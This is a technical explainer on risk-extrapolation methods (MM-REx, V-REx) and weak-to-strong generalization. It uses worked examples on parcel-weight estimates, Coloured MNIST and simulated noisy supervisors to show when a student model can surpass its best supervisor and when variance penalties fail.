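# Risk variance penalties and training a student past its best supervisor

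## What it means to go past the best supervisor

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples labeled with answers. Correct answers are often expensive or unavailable, so developers collect labels from people of uneven skill, or from other models, and train on those. The resulting model can be better than the best of its sources, for more than one reason. The reason that matters most here involves the poor sources as well as the good ones. The difference between a poor source and a better one gives a direction, and training can push a model further in that direction, past the better source.

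Suppose two people each estimate the weights of the same thousand parcels from photographs. Nobody has a scale, but past experience shows that one estimator is more accurate. For a parcel that weighs 10 kg, the better estimator writes 11 kg and the weaker one writes 13 kg. A developer then trains a model on their estimates.

Each of the two people is a supervisor, meaning any source of labels, demonstrations or preferences for training. A supervisor can also be a group of people or another model. The student is the model being trained. The photographs together with one supervisor's labels form an environment, so there are two environments here. The student's risk on an environment is its average loss against that environment's labels. With squared loss, a student that answers 12 for this parcel has a loss of 1 against the better supervisor and 1 against the weaker. A student that gave the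 correct answer, 10, would have losses of 1 and 9, because risk measures agreement with a supervisor and does not directly measure accuracy.

The standard method is average-risk training, also called empirical risk minimisation. It minimises the average loss over all examples from all environments. For the parcel above, it gives 12, which is halfway between the two labels and worse than the better supervisor's label.

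### Weights that can be negative

Average-risk training gives both supervisors the same weight. Other weights lead to different answers, which we can plot on a number line. Let λ be the weight on the better supervisor and 1 − λ the weight on the weaker one.

| Answer on the line (kg) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, weight on the better supervisor | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
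| 1 − λ, weight on the weaker | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

As long as neither weight is negative, the weighted sum is a convex combination and the answer stays between 11 and 13. If the weights still sum to one but may be negative, the sum is an affine combination and can fall anywhere on the line. At λ = 1 the student copies the better supervisor. Above 1 it goes past the better supervisor, away from the weaker one, and λ is then strictly an extrapolation weight. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also defines extrapolation as leaving the convex hull, the region that convex combinations can reach. Its two methods reach negative weights indirectly. Minimax Risk Extrapolation (MM-REx) trains against the worst weighting within a limit, and Variance Risk Extrapolation (V-REx) penalises differences between the risks.

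For this parcel, λ = 1.5 gives exactly the right answer because the weaker supervisor makes the same mistake as the better one, three times as large. Choosing λ = 1.5 therefore assumes that the supervisors err in this way. If the weaker supervisor had written 7 instead, the truth would lie between the two labels, at λ = 0.75, and λ = 1.5 would give 13, three times as far off as the better supervisor's label. An error that both supervisors share also remains in the result, whatever the weights. If both added 2 kg to their original labels because the camera makes parcels look large, the labels would become 13 and 15, the gap would still be 2, and λ = 1.5 would give 12. Li and Cai (2026) describe the general problem in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. If the truth shifts by some amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the opposite amount, all the labels stay the same, so no number of unlabelled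 photographs can distinguish the two situations.

### Weighting risks invents a supervisor

So far the weights have applied to labels. In practice a developer may prefer to weight the risks, that is, to minimise λ times the student's risk on the better supervisor plus 1 − λ times its risk on the weaker. For squared loss the two procedures are the same. Write s for the student's answer to one question and g_better and g_weaker for the labels. Then

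λ(s − g_better)² + (1 − λ)(s − g_weaker)²

= (s − [λg_better + (1 − λ)g_weaker])² + λ(1 − λ)(g_better − g_weaker)².

The last term does not contain s, so it has no effect on training. The rest is ordinary squared loss against a single target, λg_better + (1 − λ)g_weaker. With λ = 1.5, the student trains to match an imaginary third supervisor who writes 10 on the example parcel. Choosing weights for the risks therefore amounts to choosing an imaginary supervisor, and a negative weight produces one that no mixture of the real supervisors could match.

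The loss is bounded below despite its minus sign, because s² appears λ times with a plus sign and λ − 1 times with a minus sign, which leaves a coefficient of one. This holds only if both supervisors label the same questions. On a photograph that only the weaker supervisor labelled, the loss would be a negative multiple of a square, and the student could lower it without limit by giving absurd answers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the same hazard in terms of probability. Weighting risks is equivalent to measuring risk on a mixture of the environments' data distributions, and negative weights can give some examples a negative probability.

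When the labels are probabilities, the target can exceed 1. If the better supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the weaker gives it 0.6, then λ = 2 yields a target of 1.2, and the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, has no minimum. Mixing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this. *Distill What You Trust* (2026), on training a language model from several teacher models, proves that a weighted sum of the teachers' losses equals a single loss against one mixed target, provided each loss is linear in the teacher's log-probabilities. The mixed target is a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, and the algebra doesn't require the weights to be positive. In the example, the weights are 2 and −1, so "yes" scores 0.9² / 0.6 and "no" scores 0.1² / 0.4. After rescaling, "yes" has a probability of about 98 per cent.

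Li and Cai study students whose output depends linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network with fixed settings. Training such a student on mixed labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing the finished students. Full fine-tuning of a neural network breaks this linearity, so mixing the labels and mixing the students can give different results.

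### Three meanings of "better than the supervisor"

A claim that a student has outdone its supervision can mean that it beats the combined labels it trained on, beats the best single supervisor, or matches a student trained on true answers. Li and Cai show that none of the three implies another. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the better supervisor has a mean squared error of 1.00, and the weaker supervisor's error on every parcel is three times the better one's. Suppose also that the student has an error of 0.30 even when trained on true answers, and that it picks up half of the squared error in its labels. The last row uses a much cruder student instead.

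| Training labels | Error of the labels | Error of the student | Same student trained on true answers | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, λ = 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 | Beats its own labels only |
| Extrapolated, λ = 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Beats the best supervisor only |
| Extrapolated, λ = 1.5, crude student | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Matches training on true answers only |

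The equal mix is the case to watch for in practice, because its student improves on its training labels by a wide margin but is still more than twice as bad as the best supervisor. Beating the labels and beating the best supervisor are the same thing when there is only one supervisor, as in much of the literature on strong students with weak supervisors. They differ when there are two or more, and extrapolation is meant to produce a student that beats the best one.

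### Strong students beat weak supervisors anyway

Trained only on the better supervisor's labels, the same invented student would have an error of 0.30 plus half of 1.00, or 0.80. That is already lower than the supervisor's error, with λ = 1 and no extrapolation.

The best-known demonstration of this effect is OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model supervising a larger one as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy on true labels. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its supervisor as a fraction of the gain that true labels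 would have brought. A student that merely imitated its supervisor would score zero. If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on true labels 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

Across 22 language-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They recovered only about a tenth on the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 when the supervisor and student differed most in size. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that the method did not work on the preference data.

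The measure is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods on a preference dataset and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so true labels guided the search even though the students never trained on them. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

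Why should a student beat the labels it trains on? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave an answer for squared loss that needs little more than Pythagoras. Think of each possible set of answers as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor's labels. If the reachable region is convex and contains the truth, the lines from that nearest point to the labels and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Hence

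student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the mean squared distance between the student and the labels. In the parcel example, the supervisor's estimates might jump about with the colour of the wrapping in a way that the student has no means of reproducing. The student drops those errors and keeps the rest. In synthetic tests and on three datasets of molecular properties, the measured gain was almost exactly the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy.

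Misfit doesn't guarantee improvement when the student cannot represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues had the weaker network learn from the stronger one, the misfit measured how much worse the student did than its supervisor. Li and Cai give a small example with two cases, in both of which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's own error is 3 if it cannot reproduce the larger part of the supervisors' error, and 6 if it can.

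In other theoretical work, training rather than the student's architecture limits how closely it copies the supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a student that stops training before it has copied too many of the supervisor's mistakes. In one model from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), student and supervisor are equally expressive, but the student sees too few labelled examples to reconstruct the supervisor exactly. However, in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove for their model that if the supervisor is already optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the rate at which error falls as data grow.

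All of these gains arise because something stops the student from fitting its labels perfectly. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that the optimum of the usual training objective is still the weak model, or a target derived from it. Burns and colleagues similarly observed that their own baseline should recover none of the gap with unlimited data. Extrapolation moves the target itself, so a student that fitted its labels perfectly would still end up past the better supervisor if the direction was right.

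A student can also surpass its best supervisor by learning from several supervisors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games, keeping only games by players below a chosen rating. Models that saw players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. The models had in effect learned the average of many players' habits, without giving any player a negative weight. When set to play almost always the most likely move, they played the majority's choice, which filters out individual blunders. This setting was essential because, as Zhang and colleagues prove, a model that samples from the plain average can never score above the best player. Each move it makes is some player's move, so its expected score is an average of theirs. Averaging numerical estimates, by contrast, can improve on the best one. If the true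 value is 10, estimates of 11 and 8 average to 9.5, which is closer than either. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed its data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those data being less diverse.

### The control that a test of extrapolation needs

A student trained with λ above 1 may therefore beat its best supervisor entirely for reasons other than extrapolation. The obvious way to isolate the effect of extrapolation is to train the same student on the same questions, for the same number of steps, with λ = 1, and attribute only the difference in performance to extrapolation.

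*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change the reading of a result. The experiment trained a large language model to match a small expert in mathematics, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The student started at 38.9 per cent, and the expert scored 51.8. Plain distillation from the expert brought the student to 54.4, and a version that also used the contrast with a weaker model brought it to 56.5. That version beat the expert by 4.7 points, but plain distillation alone gained 2.6 of those, which leaves 2.1 for the contrast to explain.

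With more than one supervisor, λ = 1 is too easy a comparison. The test should also include the best λ between 0 and 1 and, where the answers allow it, a majority vote. Either can beat every individual supervisor by cancelling errors that point in different directions.

Tuning can also let true labels influence the result. Burns and colleagues raised the recovered gap by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks just by stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked, instead of at the end. An experimenter who uses true answers to choose λ, but not to choose when the λ = 1 student stops training, could find a gain of that size without any extrapolation.

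## Coloured MNIST: how a variance penalty extrapolates

Coloured MNIST is an image-classification task in which a misleading clue predicts the training labels better than the correct one does. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built it in 2019 to test Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues then used it to test MM-REx and V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021). The environments differ in only one respect, so a reader can work out the extrapolation by hand.

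*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset is built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled "low" and 5 to 9 "high", and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each digit is coloured red or green so that its colour matches its final label (green for "high", say) at a set rate. The rate is 90 per cent in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent at test, where green usually means "low". Because of the flipped labels, a student that judges by shape alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time in any environment. A student that judges by colour alone is right 85 per cent of the time in training.

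These two environments are not two supervisors. A single process produced all the labels, and only the colouring differs.

| How often colour matches the label | 90% (training) | 80% (training) | 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a student that uses only colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Error of a student that uses only shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The test environment lies on the same line as the training environments, but far outside their range. Weighting the 80 per cent environment by 8 and the 90 per cent environment by −7 reproduces it exactly, since 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. Risks combine with the same weights, so the colour student's test error is 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90. A developer who knew these weights could therefore train for the test environment without any examples from it. The two methods are meant for developers who don't know the weights.

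### From worst-group training to MM-REx

Average-risk training prefers colour, with a mean error of 0.15 against 0.25. An obvious remedy is to prepare for the worst. Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest weighted sum of risks that any convex combination can produce. Write R_e for the student's risk on environment e and w_e for its weight. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so

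largest Σ w_e R_e (with Σ w_e = 1 and every w_e ≥ 0) = max R_e.

In practice, the method trains on whichever environment currently has the highest risk. This doesn't help on Coloured MNIST, because the colour student's worst training error is 0.20, still lower than the shape student's 0.25. Convex combinations of the training environments cover only environments where colour matches the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and in all of those colour predicts the label better than shape does.

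MM-REx keeps the same objective but lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit w_min. To make the weighted sum as large as possible, give every environment except the worst the smallest weight allowed. The worst one then gets whatever is left, which is 1 − (m − 1)w_min for m environments. Collecting terms gives the closed form:

MM-REx risk = (1 − m·w_min) max R_e + w_min Σ R_e.

Suppose the two risks are 0.2 and 0.4 and w_min is −1. The weights are −1 on the lower risk and 2 on the higher, and the value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Another way to write the same quantity is

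max R_e + |w_min| Σ (max R_e − R_e),

which here is 0.4 + 0.2. So MM-REx is worst-group training plus a charge for every environment on which the student does better than on its worst. As w_min falls towards minus infinity, only a student with equal risks everywhere escapes an infinite charge.

The MM-REx risk is 0.20 + 0.10|w_min| for the colour student and 0.25 for the shape student, because the shape student's risk doesn't differ between training environments. The shape student has the lower MM-REx risk once w_min is below −0.5, even though the test environment is much further out, at −7.

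The negative probabilities mentioned in the previous section also appear here. With w_min at −7, one extreme of the weighted combinations is the test environment. At the other extreme, colour matches the label 8 × 90 − 7 × 80 = 160 per cent of the time, which would require mismatched digits to have a probability of −60 per cent. The colour student's "error" there would be −0.60, which does no harm here because MM-REx keeps only the highest value. More generally, as Krueger and colleagues point out, an extrapolated risk need not be convex even when the original risks are, so the convergence guarantees for worst-group training don't automatically carry over.

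### The hidden weights in V-REx

V-REx contains no explicit weights. It minimises

Σ R_e + β Var(R), where Var(R) = (1/m) Σ (R_e − mean)²

and the mean is the average of the m risks. With β = 0 this is ordinary training (if the environments are of equal size), and with a very large β almost nothing matters except making the risks equal.

The weights appear when we ask how training moves the student. Changing one risk R_e slightly changes the variance at a rate of (2/m)(R_e − mean). (It also shifts the mean, but that effect cancels because deviations from a mean sum to zero.) The gradient of the whole objective is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate risks, and environment e has the weight

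1 + (2β/m)(R_e − mean).

These weights add up to m. An environment's weight is above 1 if its risk is above average and below 1 if its risk is below average. The weight turns negative when R_e is more than m/(2β) below the mean, which happens first for the lowest-risk environment. The training step then pushes the student to do worse on that environment.

For the earlier risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and m is 2, so the weights are 1 − 0.1β and 1 + 0.1β. The first weight is negative when β is above 10. At β = 30 the weights are −2 and 4. Dividing them by two gives −1 and 2, the same weights as in the MM-REx example.

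V-REx and MM-REx behave differently as the gap between the risks closes. If the risks move to 0.29 and 0.31, the V-REx weights at β = 30 become 0.7 and 1.3, both positive, so V-REx no longer extrapolates. MM-REx still uses −1 and 2, and it swaps them abruptly if the other environment becomes the worse one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that V-REx may have done better in their experiments because its weights change smoothly.

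As noted in the previous section, a fixed negative weight can leave a loss with no minimum. That can't happen here if the risks can't be negative, because V-REx adds a non-negative penalty to them. If the student does badly enough on the lowest-risk environment, that environment no longer has the lowest risk and its weight increases.

Suppose a simplified student on Coloured MNIST answers by colour on a randomly chosen share of the images and by shape on the rest, and V-REx sets that share. To keep the arithmetic simple, risk here means the proportion of wrong answers.

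| β | Share answered by colour | Training errors (90% and 80% environments) | Test error | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.100 and 0.200 | 0.900 | 1 and 1 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.190 and 0.230 | 0.510 | −1 and 3 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.244 and 0.248 | 0.276 | −1 and 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.249 and 0.250 | 0.253 | −1 and 3 |

Training error rises in both environments as test error falls, because colour helps in training and a student that stops using it makes more errors there. Krueger and colleagues describe the effect geometrically. The student's risk, plotted against the position of the environment, forms a line with two environments and a plane with three. They call it the "risk plane" in general, and the penalty flattens it. On this task the test environment is seven times as far from the 80 per cent environment as the two training environments are from each other, so any gap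 between the training errors is seven times as large at test. A gap of 0.100 adds 0.700 to the error, and a gap of 0.004 adds 0.028.

The hidden weights in the last column settle at −1 and 3 whatever the value of β. Divided by two, they describe an imaginary environment in which colour matches the label 1.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 90 = 75 per cent of the time, making colour as good a clue as shape. V-REx therefore moves along the line only until colour loses its advantage over shape, and does not find the test environment. The value of β determines how little the student still relies on colour. This is enough on Coloured MNIST because a student that ignores colour performs equally well at every point on the line.

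Both methods also set the direction of extrapolation automatically, away from the environment where the student does well and towards the one where it does badly. Here, colour was less reliable in the harder environment, and the test environment lay further in that direction. If colour had matched the label 99 per cent of the time at test, the same training would have discarded a useful clue.

### What the experiments found

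Krueger and colleagues took their settings from the original IRM experiments and changed only the penalty. These were the accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Worst-group training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The results match what the arithmetic predicts. The methods that penalise differences lost about 16 points in training and gained about 50 at test. Worst-group training failed almost as badly as ordinary training. The differences between V-REx, IRM and MM-REx are about as large as the variation between runs.

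The original table also uses strike-through to mark results that depended on tuning on the test set. Such tuning matters a great deal on this task because the penalty has to come in at the right moment. If it is strong from the start, the network can equalise the risks most easily by giving the same answer to everything, and it learns nothing. If it comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so its risks in both environments, and therefore their variance, are close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. In these experiments the best moment was after about 100 passes through the data. Krueger and colleagues proposed raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit, a rule that needs only training data. But they found the rule by watching runs on Coloured MNIST, and they said that it needed testing on another task.

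A random search found few settings that worked with either method. Krueger and colleagues made three harder versions of the task, in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between environments, and tried 340 random settings at each level of difficulty. At some of the hardest levels, IRM did no better than chance with any setting. V-REx did better than chance in 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 per cent of trials on the three versions. V-REx was the better method, but a developer who picked settings at random would usually have failed with it too.

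Krueger and colleagues ran a cleaner test on simulated robots. They added misleading signals to the robot's observations, scaled by 1 and 2 in the two training environments and by 3 at test time. They chose the penalty and its timing on one control task and applied them unchanged to two others, where V-REx beat both IRM and ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx on DomainBed, a benchmark suite for comparing such methods on equal terms. They used the four datasets that need the least compute and chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, never from the test environment.

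| Method | Coloured MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome are collections of photographs and drawings from different sources. Averaged over the four datasets, V-REx and ordinary training differ by less than a tenth of a point. Even on Coloured MNIST, V-REx leads by only 0.1 points, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, though the suite scores this dataset differently.

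We can see why in the simplified student, whose error on the training environments is lowest at β = 0. The same would be true on held-out images from those environments, so anyone who tunes β on such data will switch the extrapolation off. To keep it on, the developer must either have some data from the test environment or already believe that the difference between the environments is misleading. The near-tie therefore partly reflects how the settings were chosen, but developers without test data are stuck with that method.

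Memorisation is a problem for IRM as well. IRMv1, the usual approximation to IRM, penalises the squared slope of each environment's risk with respect to scaling the student's output. A slope of zero means that no rescaling would lower the risk in that environment. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that low training risk by itself keeps this penalty small. A large network that memorises its training data can therefore keep the penalty small while still relying on colour. They propose extrapolating the penalties instead of the risks. One version takes the worst affine combination of the environments' penalties, as MM-REx does with risks, and the other adds the variance of the penalties, as V-REx does with risks.

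With a standard image network, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 64.7 to 68.1 per cent, and the worst-case version raised it to 66.8. Average accuracy over four datasets was 68.2 for plain IRMv1, 69.3 with the variance and 68.0 with the worst case. On PACS, ordinary training scored 76.7, higher than all three. The worst-case version did best in simulations with only ten parameters, and Yoshida and Slavakis attribute its weaker results in large networks to the abrupt switching between environments. This agrees with the earlier preference for V-REx over MM-REx, although their experiments didn't include V-REx itself.

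### How large should β be?

MM-REx has a clear derivation, and its limit w_min has a clear meaning. V-REx was introduced as a simpler substitute and worked better. Xie and colleagues objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support and did not follow from the idea of extrapolation. They proposed penalising the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance.

The argument is short. Start from equal weights of 1/m and let them move by some total distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, as long as they still sum to one. Negative weights are allowed. The weighted sum of risks grows fastest if the weights move in proportion to each risk's deviation from the mean. The largest value it can reach is therefore

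mean + c × standard deviation,

where c is √m times the distance allowed. A penalty on the standard deviation is thus exactly worst-case training over a ball of affine combinations. For two environments it is the same as MM-REx, with c = 1 + 2|w_min|. For more than two, the two methods allow differently shaped sets of weights, and Xie and colleagues show that for any given student and data some value of c makes the two objectives equal.

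The gradient of the variance is twice the standard deviation times the gradient of the standard deviation, so at any moment V-REx takes the same step as the standard-deviation penalty with c = 2β × standard deviation / m. The step is long while the risks are far apart and shrinks as they converge, so β can't be read as a fixed distance.

Because c stays fixed, Xie and colleagues could propose a rule for setting it. If the m training environments are a random sample from some population of environments and m is large, setting c = 1.96/√m makes the penalised risk an upper bound on the population's average risk about 97.5 per cent of the time. With three training environments, c is 1.13. Setting c this way improved accuracy on PACS by 0.3 to 1.4 points over ordinary training, which is less than or close to the variation between runs, and gave no consistent gain on VLCS. V-REx itself did slightly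 better than ordinary training on PACS with a penalty weight of 1 and worse with a weight of 100. These figures are all the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so they overstate the performance of every method.

The rule sets c too low for Coloured MNIST. The colour student has a mean error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so shape overtakes it only when c exceeds 2. With two environments, the rule gives 1.39. It falls short because a bound on the average environment isn't designed for a test environment far outside the training range.

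In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) also treat environments as draws from a population, but they minimise the α-quantile of the risk rather than only bounding its average. If α is 0.95, they seek the student with the lowest risk ceiling that holds in 95 per cent of environments. An α of 0.5 gives the median risk and an α of 1 gives the worst case, so the developer can choose α according to how cautious the application needs to be.

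With only a few environments, the highest observed risk is a poor guide to such a ceiling. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the observed risks and extrapolate along its tail, beyond the largest of them. If the distribution is normal, the quantile is once more the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.96 for α = 0.975, and this time it is not divided by √m, because it has to cover a single new environment. As α approaches 1, the student's risks have to become equal, as they do in V-REx when β is very large.

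An α is easier to justify than a β of 10,000. But α can be taken at face value only if the test environment comes from the same population as the training environments, and there are enough training environments to show the population's shape. For the colour student, the test error of 0.90 is 15 standard deviations above the training mean. No one would have inferred from match rates of 80 and 90 per cent that 10 per cent was a plausible next draw. V-REx succeeds there because the flat solution happens to exist, which makes the size of the shift irrelevant.

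### When do equal risks lead to the right answer?

*Rethinking GA2Ms*, a November 2026 paper on a type of interpretable model, gives the usual account of risk extrapolation, which is that a model whose risk is low and equal across its training environments should also cope with much more severe shifts.

Equal risks are not enough without a low average, since a student that always guesses at random also has equal risks. Xie and colleagues trained networks to have equal but high risks, and these networks ignored the digits and predicted from colour.

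Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems, both about causes, on when the combination is enough. They assume that all of the label's causes are among the inputs, and that the label is equally unpredictable for every input. They also assume that the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, which set or alter an input without changing the process that produces the label. A student "satisfies" the principle if it has the lowest risk among all students whose risks are exactly equal across environments.

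The first theorem covers linear relationships and squared error. If the environments include three interventions on each input, fixing it at three different values, then a student that satisfies the principle has the correct causal coefficients. Ten inputs would therefore require thirty interventions. To see why three per input are enough, suppose the student gives one input the wrong coefficient. When an intervention fixes that input at x, the student's risk is then a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so the three interventions can't all produce the same risk.

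The second theorem allows any kind of model, not just linear ones, provided that the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, as with log loss. The student learns the true causal process, but only if its risks are equal under every possible intervention on the inputs. Those interventions make up an infinite number of environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer the result as insight rather than as a practical method.

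Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the case of fewer environments. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and the rest, called environmental features, do not. In a linear setting with unlimited data, IRM recovers the right classifier if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, another classifier that uses the environmental features passes IRM's test with a lower training risk than the right one.

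Their proof extends to V-REx when the environmental features are equally noisy in every environment, and a variation on Coloured MNIST shows how the failure happens. Each digit has a border as well as a colour. In the first environment, colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time and the border 80 per cent. In the second, the rates are swapped. A student that answers by colour on half the images and by the border on the other half has an error of 0.15 in both environments, which is lower than the 0.25 available from shape. The variance is zero, so the student incurs no penalty whatever the value of β. If both clues reverse at test, its error is 0.90. The original task avoids this because it has only one misleading clue, for which two environments are just enough.

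Rosenfeld and colleagues are even more pessimistic about non-linear students. They construct one that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data and uses them everywhere else. It scores almost perfectly under both IRM and V-REx because so little of the training data falls where it uses those features. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained student on almost every input, and if the correlations reverse, it can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

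The non-linear result proves that such a student exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The networks that learned to ignore colour on Coloured MNIST were also non-linear, and they did not contain a hidden colour rule that took effect later. The linear objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on an artificial construction, and it agrees with the first theorem of Krueger and colleagues, in which the number of environments also has to grow with the number of inputs. A developer with two or three supervisors has only two or three environments, but supervisors can differ in expertise, care, taste, fatigue and many other ways. The penalty will not act on any mixture of those differences that happens to balance out across the training set.

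Supervisors also break an assumption that both theorems share, that labels are generated in the same way in every environment. Coloured MNIST satisfies this assumption, with 25 per cent of labels flipped in each environment. But two supervisors may label identical photographs, so that only the labelling differs. If one of them makes more mistakes, even a student that always gives the true label will have unequal risks, and V-REx will penalise it.

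## Environments with unequal noise: why the penalty favours the worse supervisor

A student that always gives the true answer disagrees with a supervisor only when the supervisor is wrong, so its risk against each supervisor is that supervisor's noise floor. When one supervisor makes more mistakes than another, these risks differ, and V-REx penalises the difference as though it were a fault in the student. The student can reduce the penalty by agreeing less with the better supervisor or more with the worse one, and either change makes its answers less accurate.

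### Simulations with noisy answers

Krueger and colleagues found this weakness themselves. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, they reran simulations that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues had designed to test IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In each simulation, ten numbers (the causes) and some random noise determine an answer. The answer and separate noise then determine ten more numbers (the effects). The student has to predict the answer from all twenty numbers. It should rely on the causes alone, because the link between the answer and its effects changes between environments.

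There were three training environments with 1,000 examples each, and the standard deviation of the changing noise was 0.2, 2 and 5. In half of the set-ups this noise was in the effects, and in the other half it was in the answer itself. Only the second kind resembles supervisors of unequal quality. Two further choices brought the number of set-ups to eight: whether a hidden variable also influenced everything, and whether the inputs arrived scrambled together. The table gives the mean squared error of the student's weights in the two simplest set-ups, averaged over seven runs. (The last column is explained below.)

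| Noise that changes | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| In the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| In the answer | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| In the answer | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

REx matched IRM when the answer was equally noisy in every environment. When the noise differed between environments, REx put large weights on the effects, though those weights should have been zero. With the hidden variable added, its error on those weights rose to 47, while IRM's stayed at 0.1. In the scrambled versions, REx did worse on the weights on the causes, with an error of about 8 compared with about 0.05 for IRM.

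Krueger and colleagues explain the failure with a version that has one cause and one effect. The cause is X₁, the answer is Y = wX₁ plus noise, and the effect is X₂ = vY plus noise. The student predicts aX₁ + bX₂. If σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the cause, the answer's noise and the effect's noise, the student's risk is

(a − w(1 − bv))²σ₁² + (1 − bv)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂².

If only σ₂² differs between environments, the risks are equal only when b = 0. Minimising the remaining risk then gives a = w, which is the correct student. If only σ_Y² differs, the risks are equal only when b = 1/v, and minimising the remaining risk gives a = 0. This student predicts the answer from the effect alone and gives the cause no weight. Its risks are equal because the effect also contains the answer's noise, which cancels out of the student's error when b = 1/v.

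As an invented example, let w, v and σ₁² all be 1, let σ₂² be 9, and let σ_Y² be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The correct student has risks of 1 and 4. The student that works backwards has risks of 9 and 9, so it is worse in both environments, but its V-REx objective is lower than the correct student's once β exceeds about 5.8.

One remedy is to subtract a baseline from each risk, so that an environment isn't penalised for being noisy. Arjovsky and colleagues had already discussed such baselines for worst-group training. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of the answer, Var(Y), as the baseline (last column of the table). Subtracting it reduced the error on the effects from 19 to 1 when the answer's noise changed, but it made the weights on the causes inaccurate, and the method no longer worked in the set-ups where it had worked before.

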